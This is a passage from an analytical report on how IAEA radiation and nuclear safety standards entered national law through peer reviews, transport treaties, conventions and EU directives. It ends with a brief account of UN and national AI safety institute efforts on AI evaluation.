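A third full mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the IAEA sent its report on 6 May (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). In March, Japan told the Board of Governors that the team had found a stronger regulatory framework and a highly independent regulator, and that Japan had already begun to act on the new recommendations (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026). This was the government's own summary, so it emphasised the praise.

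Japan's different responses in 2007 and 2016 suggest that a review alone was not enough to change the law. Between the two missions, Japan had suffered the Fukushima accident and replaced its regulator, and the new regulator, the NRA, had good reason to show that it took foreign advice seriously. The 2016 review probably still mattered, because it gave the NRA a specific list of legal faults and an outside authority to cite when it asked for new powers and more staff. Without it, Japan might still have reformed its inspections, but perhaps later or differently.

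### Kenya: regulations still in draft

An IRRS team visited Kenya from 20 to 29 October 2025. Kenya has no nuclear installations, but it is preparing to build a research reactor, is considering nuclear power and uses radiation sources in medicine, research and industry. The team watched inspections at a radioactive waste facility, an industrial radiography company and a teaching hospital, according to World Nuclear News' *Kenya shows strong commitment to nuclear and radiation safety* (2025). The team praised the regulator's inspection campaigns and its analysis of the results.

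Kenya already had a legal framework and a regulator. Its main legal problem, unlike Japan's, was that the government had not brought its draft regulations into force. The team encouraged the government to "complete and promulgate the draft regulations" so that the regulator could apply the legal framework effectively and consistently. Without detailed regulations, a regulator has to rely more on conditions in individual licences, so two hospitals with similar equipment may face different rules.

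Ghana's draft regulations stalled in a similar way. In such cases officials usually know what the standards require, and may have had help writing the drafts, but they still need a decision by a minister, cabinet or parliament. Reviewers can draw attention to the delay, but they cannot require the government to consider the drafts.

The team also recommended a national safety policy, enough resources for the regulator, a formal management system, and more effort where the risks are greater. Kenya may find the resources hardest to provide, partly because reviews take up staff time. The IAEA had reviewed the country's preparations for its research reactor in 2024 and the protection of its radiation workers in March 2025, and it scheduled a review of radioactive waste management for early 2026.

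If Kenya follows the suggested timetable, it will have a follow-up mission between 2027 and 2029. Until then, it will be hard to tell whether the review helped bring the regulations into force.

### Advisory missions and the IAEA's own regulator

A full IRRS mission can be more than a small regulator needs. States with small programmes can instead request an advisory mission on their regulatory infrastructure for radiation safety and nuclear security, which helps them set up or improve their system. One such mission went to Bogotá in March 2025. The agency also runs longer projects on regulatory infrastructure, including for small island states in the Caribbean and the Pacific, where a few officials may be responsible for every radiation source in the country.

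In 2024, at the Director General's request, an IRRS team examined the IAEA's internal regulator. The team included ten regulators from ten countries and two IAEA staff members. According to World Nuclear News, it found the regulatory programme well established but told the agency to develop a safety policy, check whether the regulator had enough money and staff, and consider formal arrangements to protect the regulator's independence. The regulator needed to finish documenting its management system and develop an inspection plan.

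Several of these points resemble the advice that Kenya received a year later. The IAEA had not fully met its own standards in its laboratories, where they are binding on it. This may reassure a government that receives many recommendations. It is also a reason not to judge how dangerous a country is by the number of recommendations it receives, and the IAEA warns readers of its mission reports not to compare the numbers of findings between countries.

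### Do governments act on the advice?

These reviews are voluntary, and a government can accept a mission and then change nothing. Japan did this with the 2007 advice on inspections, and the IAEA could not force it to do more.

The 2020 follow-up is good evidence that governments can also take the advice seriously. In four years Japan did enough for the reviewers to close 22 of their 26 findings, including one that required an act of parliament. But reviewers can close a finding because they trust the country to finish the work, so the figure somewhat overstates how much had changed in practice by January 2020. Japan also had a well-staffed regulator and strong public pressure after Fukushima, so other countries may well do worse.

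Follow-up missions probably also give too favourable a picture, because a government that has done nothing has little reason to invite the reviewers back. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA listed six initial IRRS missions and two follow-ups, in Latvia and Spain. One year is too short to show how many states never request a follow-up, but a count of closed recommendations would leave those states out.

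Some countries invite review missions repeatedly. The agency has designed a shorter mission for those that have completed two full rounds, each with a follow-up, because it expects reviewers to find less in areas that have changed little. A shorter mission saves work for both the reviewers and the host country, but it could miss a gradual decline in an area that looked sound several years earlier.

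The IAEA uses the results of peer reviews and self-assessments to prioritise technical cooperation activities, so a critical review can also bring practical help to countries in the programme. If reviewers find that a country's inspectors lack training, the agency can offer a course on the standard they fell short of. A regulator that depends on such help therefore has a reason to be open about its weaknesses, even when its government is slow to change the law.

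## Treaties, directives and transport rules that made the same standards binding

A container carrying a cobalt-60 source to a hospital in Kenya must be able to survive a nine-metre drop, although Kenya's own radiation regulations were still in draft in 2025. The test comes from an IAEA safety standard. Treaties on shipping and aviation make it compulsory, so it applies in Kenya without an assistance project.

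Several other binding rules draw on the standards, including two conventions, European directives and agreements between nuclear trading partners. Some copy an IAEA text almost whole, while others only require governments to take it into account.

### Transport rules since 1961

The IAEA published its first transport regulations in 1961, according to IAEA (2022), and has revised them regularly since. They now apply to a great deal of traffic, with about 20 million shipments of radioactive material a year, according to the IAEA's *International Conference on the Safe and Secure Transport*.

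The requirements first pass into the UN Model Regulations, which cover all dangerous goods, from explosives to acids. These are also only recommendations. The organisations responsible for each kind of transport then put them into their own rules:

| Text | Issuing body | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA transport regulations | IAEA | Voluntary for states, except in assisted operations |
| UN Model Regulations | United Nations | Recommendation |
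| Dangerous goods code for shipping | International Maritime Organization | Compulsory under the convention on safety at sea |
| Technical Instructions for air transport | International Civil Aviation Organization | Compulsory under the convention on civil aviation |
| European road agreement | UN Economic Commission for Europe | Binding on the states that join |
| International rail regulations | Intergovernmental Organisation for International Carriage by Rail | Binding on the states that apply them |

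The sea and air rules apply worldwide, according to the IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material*, while land transport is up to each government. In the European Union, a 2008 directive extends the road and rail rules to journeys within a single country. Tonhauser adds that Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, also bases its transport agreement on the IAEA text. Airlines mostly use a manual that their trade association publishes each year. WNTI (2020) describes this manual as consistent with both the air rules and the IAEA regulations.

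Most states joined the shipping and aviation treaties so that ships and aircraft could come and go safely. Rules on radioactive material were a small part of what they accepted, much as the safety clause was a small part of the supplementary agreements.

#### The nine-metre drop

A treatment source of 2,000 curies is about 74 terabecquerels in modern units. Under the IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2012), an ordinary package, called Type A, can carry at most 0.4 terabecquerels of cobalt-60 in a sealed source. The hospital's source therefore needs a Type B package, which must withstand a serious accident.

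To test the design, engineers drop a specimen from 9 metres onto a flat surface so rigid that a stiffer one would do no significant extra damage. It lands at about 48 kilometres per hour. They also drop it 1 metre onto a steel bar, then expose it to a fire of at least 800°C for 30 minutes. They must do the drops in whichever order will lead to the most damage in the fire. They also submerge a specimen under 15 metres of water for at least eight hours. A Type A package that weighs less than 5 tonnes and carries solid material has to survive a drop of only 1.2 metres.

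The nine-metre drop test appears in paragraph 6.4.17.2 of the UN Model Regulations, and under the same number in the shipping code and the European road agreement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has it in section 71.73 of its regulations. The height and the rigid surface are the same in all of them, so a manufacturer can design one container for a journey by lorry and ship.

A national authority has to approve a Type B package design. For most of these packages, other countries accept the certificate from the country where the design originated. The government of the hospital's country therefore does not need a test site or engineers who can judge a crash test. Radiation law inside the hospital is much harder to adopt from abroad, because local inspectors have to apply it themselves.

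#### What states still decide for themselves

States update their domestic transport rules at different speeds. Canada's regulations refer to the IAEA text "as amended", so a new edition becomes law without any change to the regulations. According to ICC Compliance Center, a company that advises on dangerous goods, the new edition takes effect two years after publication or six months after it is available in both English and French, whichever is later.

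The United States rewrites the text, which takes longer. The NRC's docket for its latest revision dates from 2016, and the commissioners approved the final rule on 13 April 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). By then the IAEA had published a newer edition. Supko (2026), in *North American Member News April 2026*, explained that the NRC wanted to stay consistent with the US Department of Transportation and in "general accord" with the IAEA standards. The United States was not receiving assistance, but its large nuclear industry ships material abroad.

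The NRC can still change these rules. In July 2026 it proposed replacing its prescriptive requirements for certifying packages (NRC 2026), but packages leaving the country by sea or air would still have to meet the international rules.

Companies take a close interest in the drafting because the text will eventually bind them. In *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025), the World Nuclear Transport Institute, which represents the industry, describes the review that led to the 2025 edition. Its consultant Pierre Malésys said the IAEA had accepted a significant number of the institute's proposals, and none of the proposals from states or international organisations that the institute considered inappropriate. The new edition also allows ten years to switch to revised activity limits. Malésys was praising his own side's work, but his account suggests how much effort companies will put into a voluntary standard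 once binding rules depend on it.

### The two safety conventions of the 1990s

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) was the first binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants, and came eight years after the Chernobyl accident. It requires each party to have national safety requirements, a licensing system, inspections and enforcement. Each party must also set up a regulator with enough authority, staff and money, and keep it effectively separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy.

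A government could meet many of these duties by following the IAEA's standards on legal frameworks, but the convention does not make the standards binding. Its preamble commits the parties to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards". It mentions international safety guidelines only as a source of guidance and notes that they change from time to time.

Article 15, for example, forbids radiation doses above the "prescribed national dose limits" but lets each state set those limits. A state that set a limit twice as high as the one in the Basic Safety Standards would not breach the article's wording, although it would still have to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

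The second treaty, on spent fuel and radioactive waste, refers more directly to the standards. The Centre for International Law's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997) requires national dose limits to be set with "due regard to internationally endorsed standards on radiation protection". The preamble names the 1996 Basic Safety Standards, so they are almost certainly among the standards meant. "Due regard" is weaker than "comply with". A government could probably set a different limit if it had considered the standards and could give reasons, but it could not ignore them.

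The IAEA's standard on waste also came before the treaty. In 1994 the parties to the first convention wanted to start negotiating a waste treaty as soon as there was broad agreement on the IAEA's principles for managing waste. The agency published those principles in 1995, and in 1997 states adopted the Joint Convention, which mentions them in its preamble. Governments therefore had a chance to settle the technical content in a voluntary text before they argued about legal duties.

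The Joint Convention also applies to countries without nuclear power, because hospitals and factories produce radioactive waste. It requires parties to ensure the safe possession, remanufacture and disposal of disused sealed sources. But it does not regulate a cobalt-60 source that a hospital is still using to treat patients.

The convention has a binding rule similar to the export check in the Code of Conduct. A party may allow exports of spent fuel or radioactive waste only if it is satisfied that the destination country has the technical capacity and regulatory structure to manage them.

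#### Review by other governments

Parties to each convention write national reports, which the other parties read and discuss at meetings that the treaty texts require to be no more than three years apart. These discussions are confidential. Neither treaty sets fines for a state that fails to meet its obligations. Each is described in its own text as an "incentive" convention, and under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, parties are to settle disagreements by consulting one another at a meeting.

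Unlike an IAEA peer review mission, this review normally gives reviewers only a government's written report and its answers to questions. But the government is legally required to submit a report, so it cannot avoid the review by not inviting anyone.

### The Vienna Declaration and the 2026 review meeting

After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that safety standards for new plants would also apply to older ones, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. The parties could not agree. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, said too many countries would have been unable to ratify the amendment for domestic reasons.

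In February 2015 they adopted the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety*, which needed no ratification and is not legally binding. It says operators of existing plants should make reasonably practicable safety improvements in good time, a softer version of the Swiss idea. It also says national regulations for preventing and limiting accidents "are to take into account the relevant IAEA Safety Standards".

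The declaration therefore refers to the standards much more directly than the treaty it supplements. Governments were willing to name the standards in a text that no court would enforce. They also decided that the national reports required by the treaty should reflect the declaration's principles, starting with the next review meeting. They asked the IAEA to consider adding the declaration's technical content to the standards, so this time a political text influenced the standards.

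By its tenth review meeting, in April 2026, the Convention on Nuclear Safety had 98 parties, made up of 97 states and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Its *Summary Report* (2026) records 5,481 written questions about the national reports. Governments answered about 96% of them on time and left 79 unanswered.

Participation was much less even. Thirteen parties sent no national report, 11 did not attend, and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 that sent no report, including Benin, Cambodia, Liberia and Mali, has a nuclear power plant. A country with no plant has little to report under this convention, but many of these states have few regulatory staff, and the treaty's review provides little information about their radiation laws if they don't take part.

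The parties said the national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with the Vienna Declaration. They adopt the summary report by consensus, so it was unlikely to name a government whose regulations had fallen behind the IAEA standards. They did acknowledge in the report that groups of countries had used different methods to judge good practice. The next meeting will be in April 2029.

### European directives

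Euratom, to which all EU member states belong, adopted its first directive on basic radiation safety standards in February 1959. Its six founding members were therefore already legally required to legislate when the IAEA issued its own Basic Safety Standards.

A directive requires each member state to reach a certain result through its own law by a deadline. If a state misses the deadline or puts the directive into law incorrectly, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines.

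EU member states had to put the current radiation directive, 2013/59/Euratom, into national law by February 2018. It limits a worker's dose to 20 millisieverts a year. In special circumstances, national authorities can allow up to 50 in a single year, as long as the average over five years stays within 20. The IAEA's 2014 Basic Safety Standards use the same two numbers but allow five-year averaging as the ordinary rule, so the directive is a little stricter.

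The two texts are similar because both follow recommendations that the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, published in 2007. The European Commission also co-sponsored the 2014 IAEA standards. A national law can therefore match the IAEA's text closely even if its drafters worked only from the directive.

Greece has had a supplementary agreement with the IAEA since 1979 and has belonged to what is now the EU since 1981. The agreement covers only IAEA-assisted operations, while the directive obliges Greece to apply dose limits to every hospital and factory. The directive is therefore a much better explanation than the agreement for any IAEA dose limits that a comparison of texts finds in Greek regulations.

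The same problem arises with the independence of regulators. The EU's 2009 nuclear safety directive, amended in 2014, requires regulators to be functionally separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. The IAEA standard on legal frameworks uses almost the same words. The directive will require such a clause in Estonia's planned nuclear act, however much the drafters use the IAEA's handbook.

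The nuclear safety directive also requires two things that are voluntary elsewhere. Member states must invite an international peer review of their national framework and regulator at least every ten years, so an EU country that hosts an IAEA mission may be doing so to meet a legal duty. The 2014 amendment also requires new plants to be designed with the aim of avoiding early and large releases of radioactive material. Seven months later, the Vienna Declaration set out much the same aim for all parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, without making it binding.

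European regulators with long experience have also chosen the IAEA standards as a starting point, though no aid depended on it. ONR reports that the standards helped shape the safety reference levels of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, a set of common expectations for nuclear plants.

Assistance played some role in countries that joined the EU later, such as Cyprus and the Baltic states, which took part in the IAEA's upgrading project in the 1990s. They had to adopt the European rules anyway, but the agency's experts may have helped them do so sooner or train the people who would apply the new laws.

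### Agreements between suppliers and buyers

A country that sells reactors, fuel or nuclear material can make an IAEA document binding on the buyer's government by writing it into a treaty between them. Tonhauser reports that states regularly did this with INFCIRC/225, the agency's recommendations on physical protection.

The seller has a strong interest in the clause because thieves could use stolen material against any country. It can enforce the clause simply by stopping supplies.

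These agreements can become out of date, because an agreement that names one revision of the recommendations does not automatically cover the next. Tonhauser was referring to the fourth revision.

Tonhauser's example concerns theft and sabotage, so it is not evidence that supply agreements spread the safety standards. Suppliers could use the same kind of clause for radiation safety. However, hospitals get most of their radioactive sources through ordinary commercial purchases, and the two governments may have no agreement covering them.

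### Which fields depended most on assistance

The binding rules are strongest where something crosses a border or where a regional organisation can enforce its law. They are much weaker for a radioactive source in daily use in a hospital outside the EU.

| Field of law | Main binding rules | Probable role of assistance |
|---|---|---|
| International transport by sea and air | Shipping and aviation treaties, which repeat the IAEA requirements | Small, mostly training for officials |
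| Radiation protection in the EU | Euratom directives | Small in the older member states, larger in some that joined later |
| Nuclear power plants outside the EU | Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets general duties | Large in countries planning their first plant |
| Radioactive waste and disused sources | Joint Convention, for the states that have joined | Considerable where the state has few experts |
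| Nuclear material at risk of theft | Physical protection convention and supply agreements | Mixed, because the IAEA and suppliers set similar conditions |
| Radiation sources in use in developing countries | No general treaty on sources | Large |

Treaties and assistance often worked together on nuclear power. Ghana joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which obliged it to have a law and a separate regulator, and the IAEA and foreign regulators helped to draft the details. In such countries, assistance supplies much of the wording of the rules that the treaty requires. The IAEA also tells governments that joining the convention may bring more opportunities for assistance.

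Radiation sources in developing countries are the clearest case for assistance, because neither the supplementary agreement nor the Code of Conduct creates a binding duty to regulate all of them. An older treaty, the International Labour Organization's Radiation Protection Convention of 1960, requires its parties to set dose limits for workers and keep them under review in light of current knowledge. Only about 50 states have joined it, and it does not cover patients or require a national register of sources.

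The binding rules therefore apply to the Kenyan hospital's cobalt-60 source mainly at the beginning and end of its life. The manufacturer has to ship it in an approved container. If Kenya has joined the Joint Convention, the government must make sure that someone stores or disposes of the source safely once the hospital no longer needs it. While staff use the source to treat patients, their protection depends mostly on national law. IAEA experts, model texts and the agency's rule on supplying sources all encouraged the government to base that law on the Basic Safety Standards, though no general treaty required it to.

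## How far national laws follow the standards, and what assistance explains

In 2024, 88 of 112 countries had a regulatory system for radiation safety that complied with the IAEA standards to a "satisfactory", "good" or "very good" level, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). So most countries that the agency helps seem to follow the standards at least reasonably well. The figure does not show whether the agency's help is the reason, or how well the laws work in practice.

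### Ratings and review findings

The ratings come from the Radiation Safety Information Management System (RASIMS), an online database of national profiles for countries in the technical cooperation programme. It serves much the same purpose as the Country Safety Profiles of the 1990s. Twelve countries had improved their profiles since the previous year, though some may only have moved from "satisfactory" to "good". The other 24 countries were below "satisfactory".

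This count is hard to compare with the one from 1993, when the agency found at least 52 states whose systems did not meet its standards. The improvement looks big, but the agency has since replaced the Basic Safety Standards twice and gained new members. A country may also earn a "satisfactory" rating without complying in full.

The 112 profiles also leave out some countries that receive help. In 2024, the Vienna Group of Ten counted 146 IAEA members that had taken part in technical cooperation, so roughly 34 of them had no published profile. The share of the 146 with satisfactory systems could be anywhere from about 60%, if none of the 34 had one, to about 84%, if all of them did. The true share is probably below the 79% in the published profiles, since a country without a working regulator may have nobody to maintain its profile.

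The IAEA was less positive in 2018, when its Safety Guide *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety* stated that evaluations over many years had revealed that "many States do not have an adequate radiation safety infrastructure in place". Some of the guide's advice is for countries with almost no system, such as how a government can use its existing laws to put some controls on radiation sources while it prepares a radiation act. The 2018 statement is compatible with the later ratings, because 24 countries with low ratings and about 34 without published profiles are still a large number.

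The IAEA carried out four full IRRS peer review missions and three follow-ups in 2024. It found that regulators had trouble working with other authorities, planning for future staff and documenting their own procedures. They also had trouble establishing regulations on workers' and patients' exposure to radiation, the core subject of the Basic Safety Standards. More generally, review teams were still recommending more independent regulators, more skilled staff, and better regulations and licensing.

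Countries with large nuclear industries have some of the same problems. In July 2025, 24 reviewers told China that its regulator's staffing had to keep pace with a fast-growing industry (World Nuclear News, *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*). They also asked China to improve how it updates its rules and guides to match the latest IAEA standards (NEI Magazine, *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*). So a country can fall behind a new edition of the standards even if it never relied on a model text.

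The ratings and missions assess whole regulatory systems. They are the best available evidence on how far countries follow the standards, but they do not measure how much of a law's wording comes from an IAEA text.

### Laws on paper and laws in use

The IAEA guide of 2018 lists 11 areas that a national system has to cover, including the legal framework, emergency plans, waste management, training and technical services such as measuring radiation doses. The guide treats passing a radiation act as a milestone, with much of the work still to come. A country can therefore have a modern act but nobody able to check the shielding around a cobalt-60 unit.

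Research on other kinds of law suggests when borrowed rules are likely to work. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared legal institutions in 49 countries, using measures such as court efficiency and corruption. They found that how a country had received foreign law mattered more than which legal tradition, such as English or French, the law came from. Institutions worked better in countries that had developed their own law, had adapted the foreign law, or had a population already familiar with its basic principles.

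This supports the IAEA's practice of leaving the drafting to national officials, who are more likely to adapt a text to their own legal system. But Berkowitz and colleagues studied whole legal systems, many of which colonial powers had imposed. A radiation act is a single technical law, and the people who most need to understand it are inspectors, hospital physicists and companies that use sources. The IAEA can train many of these people, but no course could teach a whole population a foreign legal system.

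Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a different danger in *Building State Capability* (2017). Governments sometimes copy the outward form of successful institutions, such as their laws and organisation charts, without gaining the ability to do the same work. Andrews and colleagues call this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless animals that look like dangerous ones. Donors can encourage it without meaning to, because it is easier to check that a law exists than that anyone enforces it. A government may then keep receiving support for reforms that change very little.

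If this were common in radiation safety, many countries would have good laws but regulators that did almost nothing. The 1999 figures partly fit this pattern, since far more states had a radiation law than had regulations. But some of those states may have been partway through a long process.

What happened in Ghana and Kenya was nearly the opposite of mimicry, because their regulators were doing some of their work before all the rules were in place. Both countries' regulations were stuck in draft, but Ghana's regulator was using licence conditions and Kenya's was carrying out inspections.

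A staff shortage is also weak evidence of mimicry. The IAEA reports that many regulators struggle to train replacements for staff who leave, especially those who retire. A regulator that worked well for 20 years could decline in this way while its law stayed the same. China's regulator also needs more staff because the industry it supervises is growing.

Regulators' own records would be better evidence. If an act has been in force for ten years and the regulator has carried out few inspections, refused no licences and imposed no penalties, the law probably has little effect. The IAEA supplies software that helps regulators manage this kind of information, and by September 2024 it had received more than 40 official requests for help with a new version. The records would still need checking, because an inspector can file a report after a superficial visit.

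### Four explanations for the spread of laws

Political scientists use the word "diffusion" for the process by which one country's policy choices influence another's. Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007), in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, reviewed four theories of how it happens:

- pressure: powerful states or international organisations threaten penalties or promise aid
- learning: a government concludes from its own or other countries' experience that a policy works
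- competition: a government adopts a policy to keep up with its rivals for investment or trade
- imitation: a government adopts a policy because experts and international organisations present it as what a modern state should do

In an earlier article, *Introduction*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett called the first of these coercion and the last emulation. The article dealt with the spread of economic and political liberalism, and much of the later research also concerns economic policy. The table applies the four explanations to radiation law.

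| Explanation | Which states would legislate | When | How closely they would copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | States that need radiation sources or projects from the IAEA | Shortly before a delivery or project approval | Closely on the points the IAEA checks, less so on others |
| Learning | States that have had an accident, or that know a country whose law has worked | After an accident or a clear success | Selectively, keeping what seems to work |
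| Competition | States that want reactor suppliers, investors or export markets | Soon after their rivals | Closely on rules that matter to foreign companies |
| Imitation | States whose officials have close ties to international experts | In waves, as having a law becomes normal | Very closely, even on points of little local use |

Pressure from the IAEA explains the timing of events in the 1990s fairly well, since advice alone had achieved little before the agency introduced its action plans. But the agency also sent regional experts and draft laws in the same years, so this practical help may explain the change instead. The later rule on supplying radiation sources probably added to the pressure.

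**Learning.** In the conclusion to a book on diffusion, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons argue that governments rarely have enough information to learn in the way economics textbooks describe. Learning is especially hard with radiation law, because the accidents a good law prevents are rare anyway, and a country without a regulator may not record how often workers receive excessive doses. It is much easier to learn from a disaster like the one in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, when scavengers took apart an abandoned cancer treatment machine and four people died from the radiation. By 1999 Latin America had the highest share of laws and regulations among the regions in the IAEA's project, which fits this explanation if the accident alarmed Brazil's neighbours. But many of those laws may predate the accident.

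**Competition.** Garrett and colleagues found strong support for the idea that competition for investment spreads policies where investors could see a direct link between a policy and their returns, as with taxes. Few investors choose a country because of its radiation dose limits for hospital staff, so competition probably explains little of the law on medical and industrial radiation sources. It may matter more for nuclear power, where a supplier needs a regulator that can license its reactor.

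**Imitation.** The same book also found strong support for this explanation. The IAEA terms in the Philippines' 2025 act are consistent with imitation, but they show only which texts the drafters used. A government that passed the act to attract a reactor supplier, or to qualify for a radiation source, might have copied the definitions to save time.

The four explanations mainly concern why a government wants a law, but drafting help also affects whether it can write one. A health ministry may want a radiation act for years but have no lawyer who understands the subject. If IAEA experts then help with the draft, they may largely determine when the act is ready and what it contains, even though the ministry already wanted one.

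How closely a country copies may also depend on the kind of text it receives. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) explains how the political scientist Kurt Weyland distinguishes principles, which set a general direction, from models, which supply a specific design. Weyland found that countries copied Chile's private pension system without major changes, but followed general principles of health reform in much more varied ways. The IAEA offers both kinds. Its sample regulations and definitions are ready to copy, while very different institutions can meet its requirement for an independent regulator. The Philippine act follows this pattern, with copied definitions and a regulator designed largely in Manila.

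No published study seems to have tested the four explanations on nuclear or radiation law. Gilardi cites studies of related subjects, including the spread of independent regulatory agencies and central banks. Their methods could work for radiation law, but their results may not apply. A central bank can influence investors around the world, whereas few people outside a country's hospitals and factories notice its radiation regulator.

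### Why the effect of assistance is hard to isolate

In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper comparing marriage laws in different societies. He objected that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". Social scientists still call this Galton's problem, as Gilardi explains. Radiation law has the same problem. If Ghana and the Philippines both have a register of radiation sources, one may have learned from the other, both may have used an IAEA text, or both may have followed an older practice that the IAEA also adopted.

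Gilardi also distinguishes diffusion from convergence, the process of policies becoming more similar. Laws can converge without governments influencing one another. For example, every country that starts using powerful radiation sources needs some form of licence, so lawmakers may arrive at similar rules independently. The 88 satisfactory ratings are evidence of an outcome and would be the same whichever process produced it.

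Another difficulty is that the IAEA both publishes the rating totals and runs the assistance, so it has an interest in showing progress. The profiles also depend partly on the countries. Mroz and colleagues explain that people nominated by each member state maintain its national information in RASIMS. These officials know their own system better than a visiting expert would, but they also have reasons to present it in a certain way. A good profile could help a hospital get a radiation source through the IAEA, while a poor one could help the regulator get more training and equipment, so the ratings could be too high or too low.

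Selection could also bias the comparison between assisted and unassisted states in either direction. States must request legislative assistance and peer reviews, and a government that asks for help with a radiation law has usually already decided that it wants one. It might have passed a law anyway, perhaps a few years later, and in that case a simple comparison with states that never asked would give assistance too much credit. But the IAEA uses the results of missions and self-assessments to set its priorities for technical cooperation. If it gives more help to states with the weakest systems, assisted states could look worse than the others even where the help worked well.

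There are also few unassisted states to use as a comparison. By the end of 2024, the agency's projects to develop regulatory infrastructure had reached regulators in 100 countries, including some that were not IAEA members. Most states that have never received the agency's help are rich countries with long-established regulators, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in Kenya or Ghana without it.

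Treaties and EU directives often encourage the same legal changes alongside assistance, so the case that assistance shaped national law is strongest for the everyday use of radiation sources outside the EU.

In countries outside the EU with few specialist drafters, assistance probably explains much of the detailed content of radiation laws, because the IAEA supplied the texts and helped officials use them. It may also have led some countries to pass these laws several years earlier. There is less evidence that it persuaded unwilling governments to legislate, and even less that it made regulators effective once the laws were in force.

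### A test based on the wording of laws

A researcher could learn more by comparing the wording of laws before and after assistance, in states that received it at different times. Similar work exists on constitutions. According to Gilardi, Zachary Elkins used data on almost all independent states since 1789 to study which constitutions resemble each other, and showed that Portugal's 1822 constitution borrowed heavily from Spain's 1812 constitution. Radiation laws are shorter and more recent, so they should be easier to compare.

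The study could cover states outside the EU that eventually received drafting help. For each state, the researcher would collect every radiation act and set of regulations since about 1980, and the date it first received substantial help. The IAEA would probably have to supply many of the dates of first help. Its 2025 report on nuclear and radiation safety, for example, counts the states that received written comments on their laws but does not name them.

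Each law would then get two scores, one for content and one for wording. The content score would be the share of a fixed list of IAEA requirements that the law includes, such as a national register of sources or a right of access for inspectors. The wording score would be the number of distinctive phrases that the law shares with an IAEA text but not with other likely sources, such as EU directives or the International Labour Organization's conventions. A dose limit of 20 millisieverts a year would be poor evidence for the wording score, because the IAEA and the EU both took it from the same international recommendations.

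Unusual features would be more useful, because drafters are unlikely to come up with the same ones independently. A term that a later edition of the Basic Safety Standards replaced, such as "intervention", would help date the drafters' source. A 90-day deadline for existing users to notify the regulator could come from the 1999 sample regulations.

Suppose ten states first received help in 2000 and another ten in 2010. These are the average content scores of their laws, using invented numbers:

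| | 1998 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped in 2000 | 20% | 65% | +45 points |
| Helped in 2010 | 22% | 37% | +15 points |

Both groups improved, perhaps because new treaties or falling equipment prices affected them all. The early group improved by 30 points more than the late group, which would be the estimated effect of assistance by 2008. The late group is a better comparison than states that never received help, because its governments also eventually asked for it. It is a suitable comparison only until 2010, when its own assistance begins.

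The main assumption is that the two groups would have improved at the same rate without assistance. The researcher could partly check this against earlier years. If the early group's scores were already rising faster in the 1990s, its governments were probably keener to legislate, and the estimate of 30 points would be too high.

Governments may also ask for help when they are already about to legislate, which would make the help look more effective than it was. A better comparison would use dates that the IAEA chose for its own reasons. For example, it opened a new school for drafting national safety policies to Caribbean countries in July 2024, to English-speaking African countries in April 2025 and to French-speaking African countries in June 2025. This order probably had little to do with how ready each government was to act. These gaps are too short for a study of laws, and only countries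 already working on a policy could attend. But earlier programmes may have reached different regions several years apart.

The same data could help separate the four explanations. If states usually legislated in the year before they received their first radiation source from the IAEA, pressure would be the likely reason. A rush of new laws in countries near an accident would suggest learning. Competition would be a more likely explanation if states acted soon after a rival began talks with a reactor supplier. Imitation would be the best remaining explanation if laws spread through a region where none of these events had occurred, especially if drafters copied rules for equipment their country did not have.

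To find out whether the laws work, the researcher would also need yearly figures on licences, inspections, penalties, staff and budgets. If the content score rose after assistance but the number of inspections did not, the country might be an example of mimicry. If inspections rose first, as may have happened in Kenya, training could have had an effect before the legal drafting was finished.

The test would have some weaknesses. The IAEA publishes its model texts, so states in the comparison group could copy them without asking for help. The test would then measure only what personal assistance adds to the published texts, and would understate the agency's total influence. Progress can also be very slow. Ghana received legal help and training over two decades, so any single starting date would be somewhat arbitrary. With perhaps 60 suitable states, the test could detect a large effect but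 might miss a small one.

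## AI evaluation standards and capacity building at the United Nations, 2023–2026

On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also wanted credible and independent oversight. He said nuclear energy, aviation and medicine had earned public trust because their makers were held to account.

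In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed an advisory body on AI. The next month, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and other countries followed. The institutes have since worked mainly on how to test AI, while the UN has worked separately, mainly on how poorer countries can get the computers, data and skills to use it.

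### The network of institutes

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and neither China nor India belongs.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became the network's coordinator. The American institute is part of NIST, the national standards agency. NIST (2026) said the institute would use the network to advocate for US interests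 and good measurement science.

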